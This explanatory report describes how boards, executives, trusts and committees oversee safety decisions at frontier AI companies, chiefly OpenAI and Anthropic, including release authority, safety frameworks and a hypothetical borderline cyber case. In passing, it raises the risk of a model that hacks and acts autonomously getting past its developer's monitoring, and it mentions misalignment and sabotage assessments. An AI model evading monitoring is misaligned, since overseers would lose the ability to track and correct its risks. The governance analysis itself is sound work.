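# How boards and leaders oversee safety at frontier AI companies

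## What is oversight of AI safety, and who in a company does it?

Oversight of AI safety means checking whether a company keeps the risks from its AI models under control, and stepping in when it doesn't. It matters most at frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which develop models that are among the most capable of their time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks into four groups: deliberate misuse, such as in cyberattacks; systems behaving in ways nobody intended; theft of models or data; and harms from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence. Someone in each company has to decide how much of this risk to accept and when to hold a model back, and someone else has to judge whether those decisions are sound.

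Overseeing a risk means asking managers what they know, approving or refusing their largest decisions, and replacing them if they do the job badly. The managers themselves train and test the model, build the safeguards and choose a release date. The draft *Corporate Governance Framework* (2025) from COSO, a private American body that publishes guidance on internal control, likewise gives oversight to boards and leaves executives to carry out the work. If a board starts choosing the safety tests itself, it has begun to manage, and nobody above it is left to ask whether the tests were the right ones.

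### Directors, executives and committees

The chief executive runs the company and answers to the board of directors, which supervises management and can normally appoint and dismiss the chief executive. Many directors hold no other job in the company. Because the full board meets only occasionally, it hands detailed work to committees of its own members. A board safety committee is a small group of directors who oversee safety. OpenAI has the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation and can halt a model's release.

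Companies also have safety committees made up of employees, and their names are easy to confuse with those of board committees. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) mentions two, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council. Employee committees may know far more about a model than any director does, but their members work for the executives whose plans they review, so they help manage risk rather than oversee those executives. One way to tell the two kinds of committee apart is to check who can remove the members. A committee whose members can be removed by the chief executive cannot oversee the chief executive, even if its charter gives it that role.

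Company law affects which goals directors may pursue. Directors of an ordinary American company work mainly for its shareholders. In a public benefit corporation, a for-profit form that some AI companies have chosen, directors must balance the shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. This gives them legal room to give up some profit for safety, but the law doesn't specify how much. Directors still need separate information about whether a particular model is dangerous.

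### What they oversee

The main written standard for oversight is the safety framework, a company's published policy on which model capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do about them. Usually, if tests show that a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the company must have certain safeguards in place. The best-known early examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, thirteen more developers agreed to publish frameworks (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025, *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*). The versions that Schuett examined from the three leading companies all committed the companies to pause development and deployment if safeguards fell short. But Schuett also noted that a pause would cost a company so much that the people applying the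 framework have strong reasons to find the safeguards adequate.

A system card is a document that a company publishes with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. Because the card is public, a director who has read only that knows about as much as a customer who has read it carefully. Cards vary widely in how much they disclose. Brundage and colleagues found that they often omit details of method, and that some mention outside evaluators without naming them.

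Internal deployment is a company's use of a model in its own work, often before any public release. Staff might use a new model to write software or run experiments before outsiders know it exists. A developer could also keep a dangerous system for internal use only, so people who test public products couldn't examine it. Decisions about internal deployment therefore need their own oversight.

### The three lines model

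Large companies in other industries have a standard way to divide this work, the three lines model. It took shape in banking around 2000 and spread after the financial crisis of 2007–2008. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) publishes the best-known version, and its *Statements of Position* include an update from July 2026. In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, Schuett (2022) cites a 2015 survey of internal audit professionals in 166 countries, in which 75% of respondents said their organisation followed the model. Schuett also explains how an AI company could apply it.

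To see how that proposal would work, suppose a research team is training a model that turns out to be good at finding security holes in software.

- **The research team owns the risk.** Its lead has to find out how capable the model is, put safeguards in place and report the results upwards. This is the first line.
- **The risk team helps and challenges.** It might ask whether the testers tried as hard as a real attacker would, or whether the result crosses a threshold in the safety framework. This is the second line.
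- **The internal auditors check both teams' work.** They can sit in on the meetings where staff discuss the test results, interview the people involved, read the records, and hire outsiders to attack the safeguards. They report to the board, usually through its audit committee, and management does not direct them. This is the third line.

The board gets information from two sources. The chief risk officer, who heads the risk team, tells directors how large the risk is. The head of internal audit tells them how far to trust that assessment, for instance by reporting flaws in the method behind it. Campos and colleagues add that the chief risk officer should not own any of the risks, since an executive who makes a decision is badly placed to challenge it.

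The lines describe roles, which don't always match departments. The Chartered IIA's *New lines* explains that nobody can be independent of management while doing management's job, so an auditor who takes over running a safeguard has to leave auditing it to someone else. Schuett places a legal team with the risk owners if it holds decision power, and with the advisers if it only writes opinions. Schuett would also avoid giving the risk team's job to an AI company's existing safety, ethics or policy staff, who rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management.

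Critics of the model say that the risk team may not realise it sees only what the researchers choose to show it, and that spreading a duty over several teams can leave each assuming that another is handling it. Schuett found no good study of whether the full model reduces risk, and offered it as a plausible arrangement that has long been used.

AI companies did not seem to have adopted the model either. In 2022 Schuett found no public sign of it at AI research laboratories. The large technology companies had internal auditors, but they often neglected AI's risks to society. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) still described the checks at frontier companies as mostly narrow and technical, with outside specialists testing an AI model for one dangerous ability, such as hacking or deception. Such tests can show what the AI model does in the laboratory,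 but not whether the company would act on a bad result.

### Why the job is hard

Non-executive directors work part-time and learn about the company mainly from the executives they are supposed to supervise. The board is legally responsible, but the executives have the information. Economists call this a principal–agent problem. Schuett warns that executives may tell a board what they think it wants to hear. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in 2023 after directors reportedly felt that he had withheld information from them, which shows how serious the problem can become.

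The problem can arise without dishonesty. Campos and colleagues describe how incentives to report good news, repeated at each level of management, can filter out bad news until senior leaders receive only a small fraction of the information they need. A chief executive can then pass on a falsely reassuring picture in good faith. Sometimes nobody at the company has an accurate picture, because dangerous abilities can appear unpredictably in training and developers have discovered some abilities only long after release.

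A duty to report to the board provides only limited oversight on its own. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's promise that a staff member would report to the directors every quarter on the progress of its policy and on how its systems scored on a set of benchmarks. The paper rated this 10% as a system for informing senior management and the board. It rated the same policy 0% for having people who advise and challenge management, because the policy mentioned none. Under this policy, directors would receive the scores every quarter, but nobody would be assigned to tell them why the scores might be misleading.

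Campos and colleagues point out that an AI system can be dangerous while it is still in training, whereas an aircraft's safety risks begin when it flies. They want companies to do most of their risk work before the final training run. Some protections, such as strong security around the model, take a long time to build, and the commercial pressure to cut corners grows as a release date approaches. A board vote on release therefore comes late. By then the company has spent the money to develop the model and told its sales staff to expect a product, and its own engineers may have been using the model for weeks. Directors who want a real choice need to hear about a model before training starts, and again before internal deployment.

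### How safety differs from financial reporting

Boards already oversee one technical subject that most directors could not handle alone, the company's accounts. A director with no training in accountancy can rely on rules that the company did not write and on an outsider qualified to apply them. Management prepares the financial statements under recognised standards, either international (IFRS) or American (US GAAP), and a certified accounting firm checks whether the statements comply. American law requires listed companies to have a board audit committee and to hire an external auditor, and a separate public body oversees the auditors.

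Very little of this exists for AI safety. There is no agreed level of acceptable risk. In aviation, the American regulator limits catastrophic failures to less than one per billion flight hours. In early 2025, Campos and colleagues found no AI developer that had explicitly set itself a comparable limit, let alone had one imposed by a regulator. Safety is also harder to assess than a company's accounts, which mostly record past transactions, because a safety judgement often concerns an event that has never occurred.

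The rules for outside checks are just as unsettled. Brundage and colleagues called standards for third-party assessment "nascent" in January 2026. Evaluators work under private contracts, and developers can influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and whether it is published. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, the highest of which would let an auditor rule out serious deception by the company. They judge that the best current practice reaches the lowest level and that the top two are not yet feasible.

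Governments have begun to press AI companies on safety oversight. Six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX) signed the voluntary White House accord on 29 September 2026 and have since agreed to dates for implementing it. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), each company is to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards for its technical safety controls by 31 January 2027. Each also aims to convene an independent board committee by the January date to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. This order would be unusual in accounting, because the deadline for hiring auditors falls a month before the deadline for the standards, which the companies set themselves.

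The accord also does not specify who may carry out the audits. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it sets no qualifications for auditors, does not define independence and has no rule for conflicts of interest. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would gain from strict entry rules. The objection is still a good one, because two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different rigour, and a director reading a favourable report would have no standard for judging how rigorous the audit was.

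Financial auditing doesn't guarantee honesty. Brundage and colleagues cite the collapses of Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. They also describe a lasting public belief that an audit promises the absence of fraud, though auditors take on a more modest job. Dependence on a few clients could well be worse in AI, where a specialist auditor has only a handful of frontier companies to work for. The remedies Brundage and colleagues propose include disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies, and an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation.

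## Who inside the company decides that a model is safe enough?

At OpenAI, the chief executive decides whether a model is safe enough to release, or picks someone else to decide. At Anthropic, the chief executive shares the decision with the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who runs the company's safety framework. Neither company needs its board's consent for an ordinary release. The people who test a model can advise and object, but they don't make the decision.

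The entries below for OpenAI and Anthropic are based on the frameworks they were using in the summer of 2026. Those for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (now owned by SpaceX) are based on frameworks from 2025 and may be out of date.

| Company | Who assesses | Who recommends | Who decides | Who hears about it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety researchers, grouped by type of risk | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a designate | The SSC; employees can ask for a summary |
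| Anthropic | In-house experts on each risk | Internal reviewers comment, without a vote | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; also the board and trust if marginal risk plays a major role | Board, trust and at least 200 employees |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | Evaluation teams | Unclear | One or more senior councils | Government, if a serious risk remains |
| Meta (2025) | Research and product teams | Reviewers from several disciplines | A leadership team | Unclear |
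| xAI (2025) | An owner for each type of risk | Unclear | Unclear | Authorities, in an emergency |

Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 left approval to "appropriate" governance bodies and gave three councils as examples. Meta's framework from the same month gave the decision to a leadership team without naming its members. xAI wanted an owner for each type of risk, so employees would know where to raise a concern but not who could stop a launch. Such loose wording makes it hard to hold anyone responsible, because several people can each truthfully say the decision was someone else's. Google, Meta and SpaceX could use the internal standards required of them under the White House accord to name the person who decides.

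### OpenAI's advisers and its decision-maker

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which means speeding up AI research itself. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A High model makes an existing route to severe harm significantly easier, and a Critical model opens a new route. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Models at either threshold need adequate safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development.

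Before OpenAI releases a model, staff run automated tests and write up the results in a Capabilities Report. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of leaders from different parts of the company. The group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold, and it can ask for more evidence first, such as attacks by human experts or laboratory studies by outsiders. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report, which covers how the harm could occur, what protections are in place, how well they work and how much risk remains.

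The group then recommends release, asks for more testing, or finds the safeguards too weak and proposes changes. OpenAI wants requests for testing or changes to be as targeted and non-disruptive as possible while still reducing the risk. That is reasonable for a company with many launches, though it means whoever wants a delay has to justify it.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group sends its recommendation to "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Leadership makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. It can also decide without the group's participation, so that the group cannot "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

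Leadership also appoints the group's members and its chair. Members serve one-year terms, and leadership decides whether to reappoint them. The chair makes any final decisions the group needs, but a chair who repeatedly opposed launches would know that leadership could decline to reappoint them.

It has become harder to tell who prepares the evidence. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied disbanding it. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) gives both accounts, which differ less than the headlines did. Senior researchers now lead the work on each type of risk separately, and OpenAI says they all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain.

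Constantin concludes that no single team now sees all the risks. If so, Jain and the Safety Advisory Group have to work out the overall risk themselves, which matters because dangers can combine. OpenAI's framework gives the example of a model that can hack and also act alone for long periods. Such a model might get past the company's monitoring, and OpenAI could then lose track of every other risk too. A cybersecurity lead and a self-improvement lead might each report a tolerable result and miss the combined danger.

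OpenAI has added to the framework since April 2025 without changing who decides. In May 2026 it published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it meets Californian and European law. This document covers much smaller disasters than the older framework does, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from one incident. It also gives the directors of OpenAI Ireland oversight of risk for European purposes, but refers to the 2025 procedure for release decisions. OpenAI (2026) described the older framework as still "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

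On 18 August, OpenAI promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to "evolve" its Preparedness Framework, and Axios reported in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that work had begun. But OpenAI was still classifying models by the framework's existing thresholds on 3 September, when it published its *Safety overview* (2026) for the release of GPT-6 Astra.

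### Anthropic's two signatures

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) centres its safety procedure on the Risk Report, which the company publishes every three to six months. In-house experts assess the models and write a draft. Colleagues check the draft for weak methods and missing evidence, and Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too. This is the procedure in version 3.4, dated 8 July 2026, the policy's fifth version that year.

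The report and the comments then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decide whether the assessment is good enough and, based on it, what Anthropic may develop or deploy. After approving the report, they promptly send it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, along with their decisions and the internal feedback. At OpenAI, the SSC has the right to ask for information, but the framework doesn't commit the company to sending it the staff's criticisms.

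The Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions to develop or deploy models. The officer also signs reports, proposes changes to the policy, makes judgement calls about what it means, checks major contracts against it, makes sure the work has enough resources, and handles reports of rule violations.

These duties give one person enough knowledge to challenge a chief executive on the details. They also mean the same person helps write the rules, applies them, and hears complaints about how well they work. Anthropic partly addresses this problem by letting staff send a complaint to an executive who doesn't report to the officer. If the complaint concerns the officer's own conduct, at least one recipient must be a director.

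Anthropic has no stated rule for disagreements between the chief executive and the officer. The policy is most naturally read as requiring both to approve, which would give the officer a veto. The strength of that veto would depend on who can remove the officer, which the policy also doesn't cover.

Anthropic does not write a Risk Report for each new model, so some releases rest on the officer's approval and whatever analysis exists at the time. It promises to publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed for chemical and biological weapons, high-stakes misalignment or automated research. If it uses a model only internally, it has 30 days to publish after determining that the model could pose significantly greater misalignment or automated research risks than earlier ones. Staff could therefore use such a model for a month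 before the analysis appears.

The trust's role has grown. According to Anthropic (2026), version 3.2 of the policy, from April 2026, gave trustees regular briefings and the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the choice of reviewers.

Anthropic and OpenAI differ more sharply over who can change the rules. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer propose changes to the policy, and the board must approve them after consulting the trust. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework, and leadership decides. An OpenAI chief executive who wants a looser threshold can therefore approve one, unless the board steps in.

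### When rivals' models count as a reason to go ahead

Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds to what other developers' models already pose. Suppose attackers have a 5% chance each year of causing a catastrophe with the models already on sale, and one more release would raise this to 5.2%. A company might justify the release by citing the marginal risk of only 0.2 percentage points, even though the total risk of 5.2% is alarming.

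Before February 2026, Anthropic had committed to reducing the absolute risk from its models to an acceptable level, whatever its competitors did. It dropped that commitment because it came to see reducing risk as a collective action problem. If one careful developer stops and the others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research on the best models.

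The main problem with this argument is that every developer can use it. If five companies have nearly identical models, taking any one off the market would change almost nothing, because attackers would switch to another. Each company can then correctly report a marginal risk close to zero, even though the five together created the whole danger. The argument also depends on facts that a company can hardly check, such as how good a rival's unreleased models are and whether the rival would slow down too.

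If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, it promises to delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

In other situations, the procedure depends on how much Anthropic relies on the comparison. If Anthropic judges the risk from the industry's systems to be high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, the Risk Report must also compare its models and safeguards with its competitors', explain how this affected its assessment, describe any benefits of continuing, and set out what Anthropic did to warn the public and encourage regulation. The chief executive and the officer can still approve the report by themselves unless marginal risk plays "a major role"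 in the decision. In that case, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve it.

Anthropic doesn't define "major". One workable test would be whether the argument for going ahead still holds without any mention of competitors. If it doesn't, the comparison with them played a major role.

The officer currently interprets the policy and is also one of the two people who would have to give up the final say, so the officer can rule that neither has to. The board and the trust could spot a doubtful ruling when they receive the report, but the approval would already have gone through. Anthropic could easily fix this by letting any director or trustee demand the full vote.

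OpenAI accepts a similar argument under stricter conditions. It may lower its required safeguards if another developer has released a model with High or Critical capability without comparable protection. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its own safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and stay more protective than the other developer. Anthropic puts more emphasis on who has to accept the argument, whereas OpenAI doesn't require a board vote. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group already considers rivals' released models when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient.

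### A borderline cyber result

Heron, a hypothetical model, is nearly ready for release. Testers set it to attack ten well-defended computer systems. In two, Heron finds a flaw that nobody knew about and builds a working attack without help. In three more, it succeeds after an expert gives it a hint. It fails against the other five.

**At OpenAI**, the question is whether Heron has reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model can reach it by developing working attacks on unknown flaws in "many" hardened, critical systems without human intervention. It is unclear whether two out of ten counts as "many", and with another week of testing, Heron might repeat without hints the three successes that needed them. The staff put this in the Capabilities Report, and the Safety Advisory Group would probably ask for deeper tests.

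Suppose those tests are inconclusive too. In its newer framework, OpenAI says it has treated models as over a threshold when it couldn't rule that out, even without direct evidence that they had crossed it. This is a good habit, but OpenAI describes it as past practice, not a requirement. The group could treat Heron as Critical out of caution, or decide the evidence falls short and treat it as High.

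If Heron is rated High, OpenAI needs strong security, protection against misuse before an outside release, and protection against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. If Heron is rated Critical, OpenAI must halt further development under the framework until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. The group makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a designate decides.

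On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that its Astra model might have Critical cyber capabilities. It kept many Astra workloads on hold until they met new security requirements, and let others continue. On 1 September, it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the Critical threshold and that the safeguards were now sufficient for release. Customers got the model two days later, less than four weeks after the first warning.

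OpenAI had a precedent for acting before the evidence was complete. As it recalled in August, it had strengthened safeguards and expanded testing in June 2025, when its models were only approaching the High threshold for biology. The Astra decision fits the written procedure less well. In 2025, OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but the model reached that threshold before the update.

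The framework required OpenAI to halt development, but the company continued some of it under stricter controls. OpenAI may have judged that these controls already amounted to a Critical standard, which would be a defensible reading. Neither of its two posts on the delay names who made that judgement or reports what the Safety Advisory Group recommended.

**At Anthropic**, the difficulty with Heron is different, because none of the four capability thresholds in the Responsible Scaling Policy is about hacking. They cover known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Anthropic can still analyse cyberattacks in a Risk Report, since its list of threats is a minimum. Heron might also meet the misalignment threshold if staff relied on it heavily and gave it access to sensitive systems. But a high hacking score alone doesn't trigger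 the separate analysis that Anthropic promises for some releases between reports.

If the launch fell between two Risk Reports, the Responsible Scaling Officer would have to approve it based on the evidence available at the time. The trust should learn the test results in its regular briefings. Anthropic does not promise the board similar briefings, so the directors might first read about Heron in the next Risk Report.

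Now suppose Heron does go into a Risk Report. The experts describe the ten attacks, and a reviewer objects that an attacker could supply the same hints as the tester. The chief executive and the officer accept that the risk is high but want to go ahead because a competitor has been selling an equally capable model since spring. Their case depends on this comparison, so marginal risk plays a major role, and the board and the trust must approve. With the same test results, the chief executive and the officer could have approved the report by themselves if they had concluded that Heron's safeguards were strong enough and mentioned the competitor only as further support.

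Close calls like Heron's already occur, and as the evidence gets less decisive, the outcome depends more on who judges it. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automated research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It still published a sabotage risk assessment of the model, as it had promised to do for its most capable models.

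### Should the person who gains from a release approve it?

A chief executive is responsible for revenue, fundraising and keeping up with competitors. Delaying a release hurts all three, while the harm it is meant to prevent might never have happened. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public in 2026, when a late product would have been especially unwelcome. Critics see little difference between a chief executive deciding that a model is safe enough and a sales director signing off an aircraft's safety tests.

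People who defend letting the chief executive decide want one informed person to be accountable. In a committee, responsibility can be spread so widely that nobody feels it, and it is hard to question members afterwards about a launch that each of them only half-approved. The chief executive can also move engineers to a safety problem or stop a training run the same day, which an outside director who has read a summary cannot do.

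Executives sometimes choose safety even when it is expensive. While OpenAI was holding back parts of Astra's development, it was also devoting computing power to new monitoring, which it estimated used roughly 20% as much as running the monitored models. On 28 September, it confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. This is evidence against the claim that a company that profits from releases will always find its models safe enough.

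OpenAI's decision to withhold an update to GPT-6 Astra is weaker evidence that the procedure works, because the original was already on sale and withholding the update probably cost the company less than withholding the original would have. These cases also don't show how often leadership has overruled its advisers. Finding out would require comparing the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations with the decisions that followed.

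Having one accountable decision-maker also works only if that person hears bad news. After OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni, who worked on safety and alignment, they told the Safety Advisory Group and the SSC in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak. Wang had helped to lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use, and Balesni had worked on alignment evaluations. The three dispute the reasons for their dismissal and are not neutral witnesses. But if they are even partly right about the mood, the reports that reach the chief executive will understate the concerns of the people who write them.

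Accountability is a good enough reason to leave the decision with one person, but not to let that person choose the advisers or go against their advice without explaining why. OpenAI keeps a record of the Safety Advisory Group's reasoning and promises to publish its own reasons for major deployments, but it has no rule requiring leaders to explain why they rejected a recommendation.

A better arrangement would keep the chief executive as the decision-maker and have the board's safety committee appoint the group's chair. If the chief executive wanted to go against the group, the committee would receive both sets of reasons before the release. This might delay the release by a few days, and colleagues might be more guarded with a chair the board had chosen. Those drawbacks look small compared with a mistaken release at the Critical level. Anthropic's directors already receive the internal objections,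 so the company would only need to send them before the chief executive and the officer decide.

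## Can a board or trust overrule the chief executive?

A board of directors can normally dismiss the chief executive, but whoever chooses the directors can then replace the board. At OpenAI, a charity appoints every director of the commercial company. At Anthropic, a trust elects most of the directors. Mark Zuckerberg controls the shareholder vote at Meta, and Elon Musk controls it at SpaceX, so either would probably soon replace a board that defied him.

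In the table, "the rules" means a company's safety framework and also the arrangements that give its overseers their power.

| Company | Who can dismiss the chief executive | Who can halt a release | Who can remove directors | Who can change the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The commercial board | The SSC or the commercial board | The Foundation | Leadership changes the safety framework; the structure must meet two attorneys general's conditions |
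| Anthropic | The board | The board | The trust (four seats) and the founders (three) | The board changes the safety framework; founders and employees together can overrule the trust |
| Alphabet | The board | The board | Larry Page and Sergey Brin | Page and Brin, for the structure |
| Meta | The board, if Zuckerberg lets it | The board, if Zuckerberg lets it | Zuckerberg | Zuckerberg |
| SpaceX | The board, if Musk lets it | The board, if Musk lets it | Musk | Musk |

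### OpenAI's Foundation

OpenAI started as a charity, and a charity still controls it. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation under the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation holds a 26% stake, but its power comes from being able to appoint and remove every director of the commercial company (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

The OpenAI Foundation has two ways to overrule Sam Altman. Its Safety and Security Committee can order the company to hold back a model. If Altman ignored the order, the Foundation could replace the company's directors with people willing to dismiss him. Directors would hesitate to go that far, because Altman returned within days when an earlier board dismissed him in November 2023.

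The SSC began with much less power. When OpenAI's board created it in May 2024, Altman was one of the four directors leading it, and five of his senior employees were also members. It had 90 days to review the company's safeguards and make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). Such a committee could collect good information, but it could hardly overrule Altman.

In September 2024 OpenAI made the SSC an independent committee of the board, without Altman or his staff. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) lists four members: Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning, as chair; Adam D'Angelo, who runs the website Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, formerly Sony's top lawyer. Company leaders would brief the committee on safety tests before major releases. Together with the full board, the committee could delay a release until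 the company had dealt with their concerns.

OpenAI also promised in 2024 that the SSC would approve a new framework with clear criteria for launching models. But under the Preparedness Framework of April 2025, leadership decides on changes to the framework. The promised framework may be a different document. If it is the same one, the committee still has a say over individual models but has lost its say over the standard.

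### The attorneys general's conditions

OpenAI needed California and Delaware to accept its restructuring because a state's attorney general can sue to protect charitable assets. It signed a memorandum with California's attorney general in October 2025. Stokel-Walker reports that the memorandum lets OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) require the company to change its safety procedures or halt a release, even when a model meets the company's own thresholds.

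The last condition matters most because, without it, a chief executive could answer any objection by showing that the model had passed the Preparedness Framework's tests. The committee can now reply that the tests were too easy. The committee also no longer depends on the goodwill of the board that created it, since OpenAI has made a commitment to a public official.

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, set similar conditions and added some about the directors themselves. On questions of safety and security, the commercial company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' returns. This is stricter than the usual balancing rule for a public benefit corporation. The SSC's chair may not sit on the commercial board but may attend its meetings and see the information its members get. OpenAI also agreed that, within a year, at least two Foundation directors would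 not serve on the commercial board, and that it would notify Jennings before making significant changes to its governance.

The committee's power to halt a release doesn't clearly cover internal deployment. To stop engineers from using a risky model, the committee would have to rely on its broader power to require changes to safety procedures. OpenAI's lawyers could dispute how far that power extends, and the engineers would probably keep using the model in the meantime.

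The conditions could also change. In June, Fortune (2026) quoted a critic who would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement, should its structure make it hard to sell shares at a good price. The attorneys general could refuse, but they are elected officials with many other duties, and their successors may care less about the terms.

It is hard to tell whether the SSC has ever used its power. In November 2025 the Associated Press asked Kolter whether the committee had ever halted or changed a release, and he declined to answer, citing the confidentiality of its work. A committee can influence a launch without a formal order, for instance by asking a question that nobody can answer before the planned launch, but the public could not distinguish such a committee from one that always agreed with management.

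### The same people on both boards

When the restructuring took effect, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the commercial board, including Altman, who was therefore a member of the body meant to oversee his company. Directors who serve on both boards know the business better than outsiders would, but they also have to review their own decisions. For example, if the commercial board approved a budget that depended on launching a model in March, three of the same directors might have to decide in February, as members of the SSC, whether to stop the launch.

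Ellen Aprill, a law professor who studies charities, told Stokel-Walker that the 2025 terms protect the public better than earlier proposals, which would have left the charity mostly giving out grants. But she said that with so many directors on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." The Foundation also has a financial incentive not to halt an important model, since doing so could reduce the value of its 26% stake. Its directors don't personally own that stake, but they may have plans for how the Foundation would spend the money.

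In September 2026 the Foundation appointed the alignment researcher Paul Christiano as its second director from outside the commercial board. He serves on the SSC and attends commercial board meetings as a non-voting observer. His appointment appears to satisfy Delaware's two-director condition, about seven weeks before the deadline.

It also gave the committee an expert who is openly worried about AI risk. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three. Christiano wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level, and asked the public to judge developers by behaviour it can verify. Having said this publicly, Christiano will find it awkward to quietly approve a weak safety argument.

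Christiano still has only one vote. If D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman remain on the SSC and on the commercial board, they can outvote Kolter and Christiano three to two. Delaware's condition covers only the chair, but OpenAI could remove this weakness by giving people from outside the commercial board a majority on the SSC.

### Anthropic's five kinds of share

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October, describes five classes of share, which separate ownership of the company from control over it.

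| Class | Who holds it | What its holders vote on | Share of profits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | General matters, with at most 49.9% of the vote | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing most of the directors | No |
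| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Anthropic's trust uses its single Class T share to choose four of the seven directors. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains why the company wanted this arrangement. Public benefit corporation law lets directors consider the public's interests but doesn't make them answer to the public. If only shareholders elect directors, a director who turns down profit for the sake of safety can lose their seat. Trustees with no financial interest in the company can protect that director.

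The trust has five seats, four of which were occupied in late October. The trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity and chairs the trust; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former head of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Kevin Frazier, a law professor, told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" and noted that the founders had helped choose the first trustees.

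None of the four trustees is known mainly for work on controlling AI. Kingston, a business ethics professor, noted before Stubbs joined that foreign policy and economic disruption were better represented than loss of control. Mowshowitz read the prospectus and, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), described the trust as a good governance body but "not an AI safety body." A former central banker should be good at noticing when people in an institution are fooling themselves, and trustees can hire experts, but they would have to know when to ask for help.

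### How the trust could stop a release

The trustees can't simply order Anthropic to hold a model back. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the prospectus expressly denies them authority over daily management or strategy. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, they vote directly on a Risk Report when comparisons with rivals play a major role in it. Otherwise, they have to work through the directors.

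Suppose the trustees learned in a briefing that Anthropic was about to launch Heron, the hypothetical model with a borderline hacking score, and thought the launch was a mistake. They would call the four directors they had elected. If all four agreed, those directors could outvote the other three and tell the chief executive, Dario Amodei, to wait. They could also dismiss him. But directors owe their duties to the company, not to the trust, so one of the four might vote for the launch anyway. The trust could then remove that director and look for a replacement.

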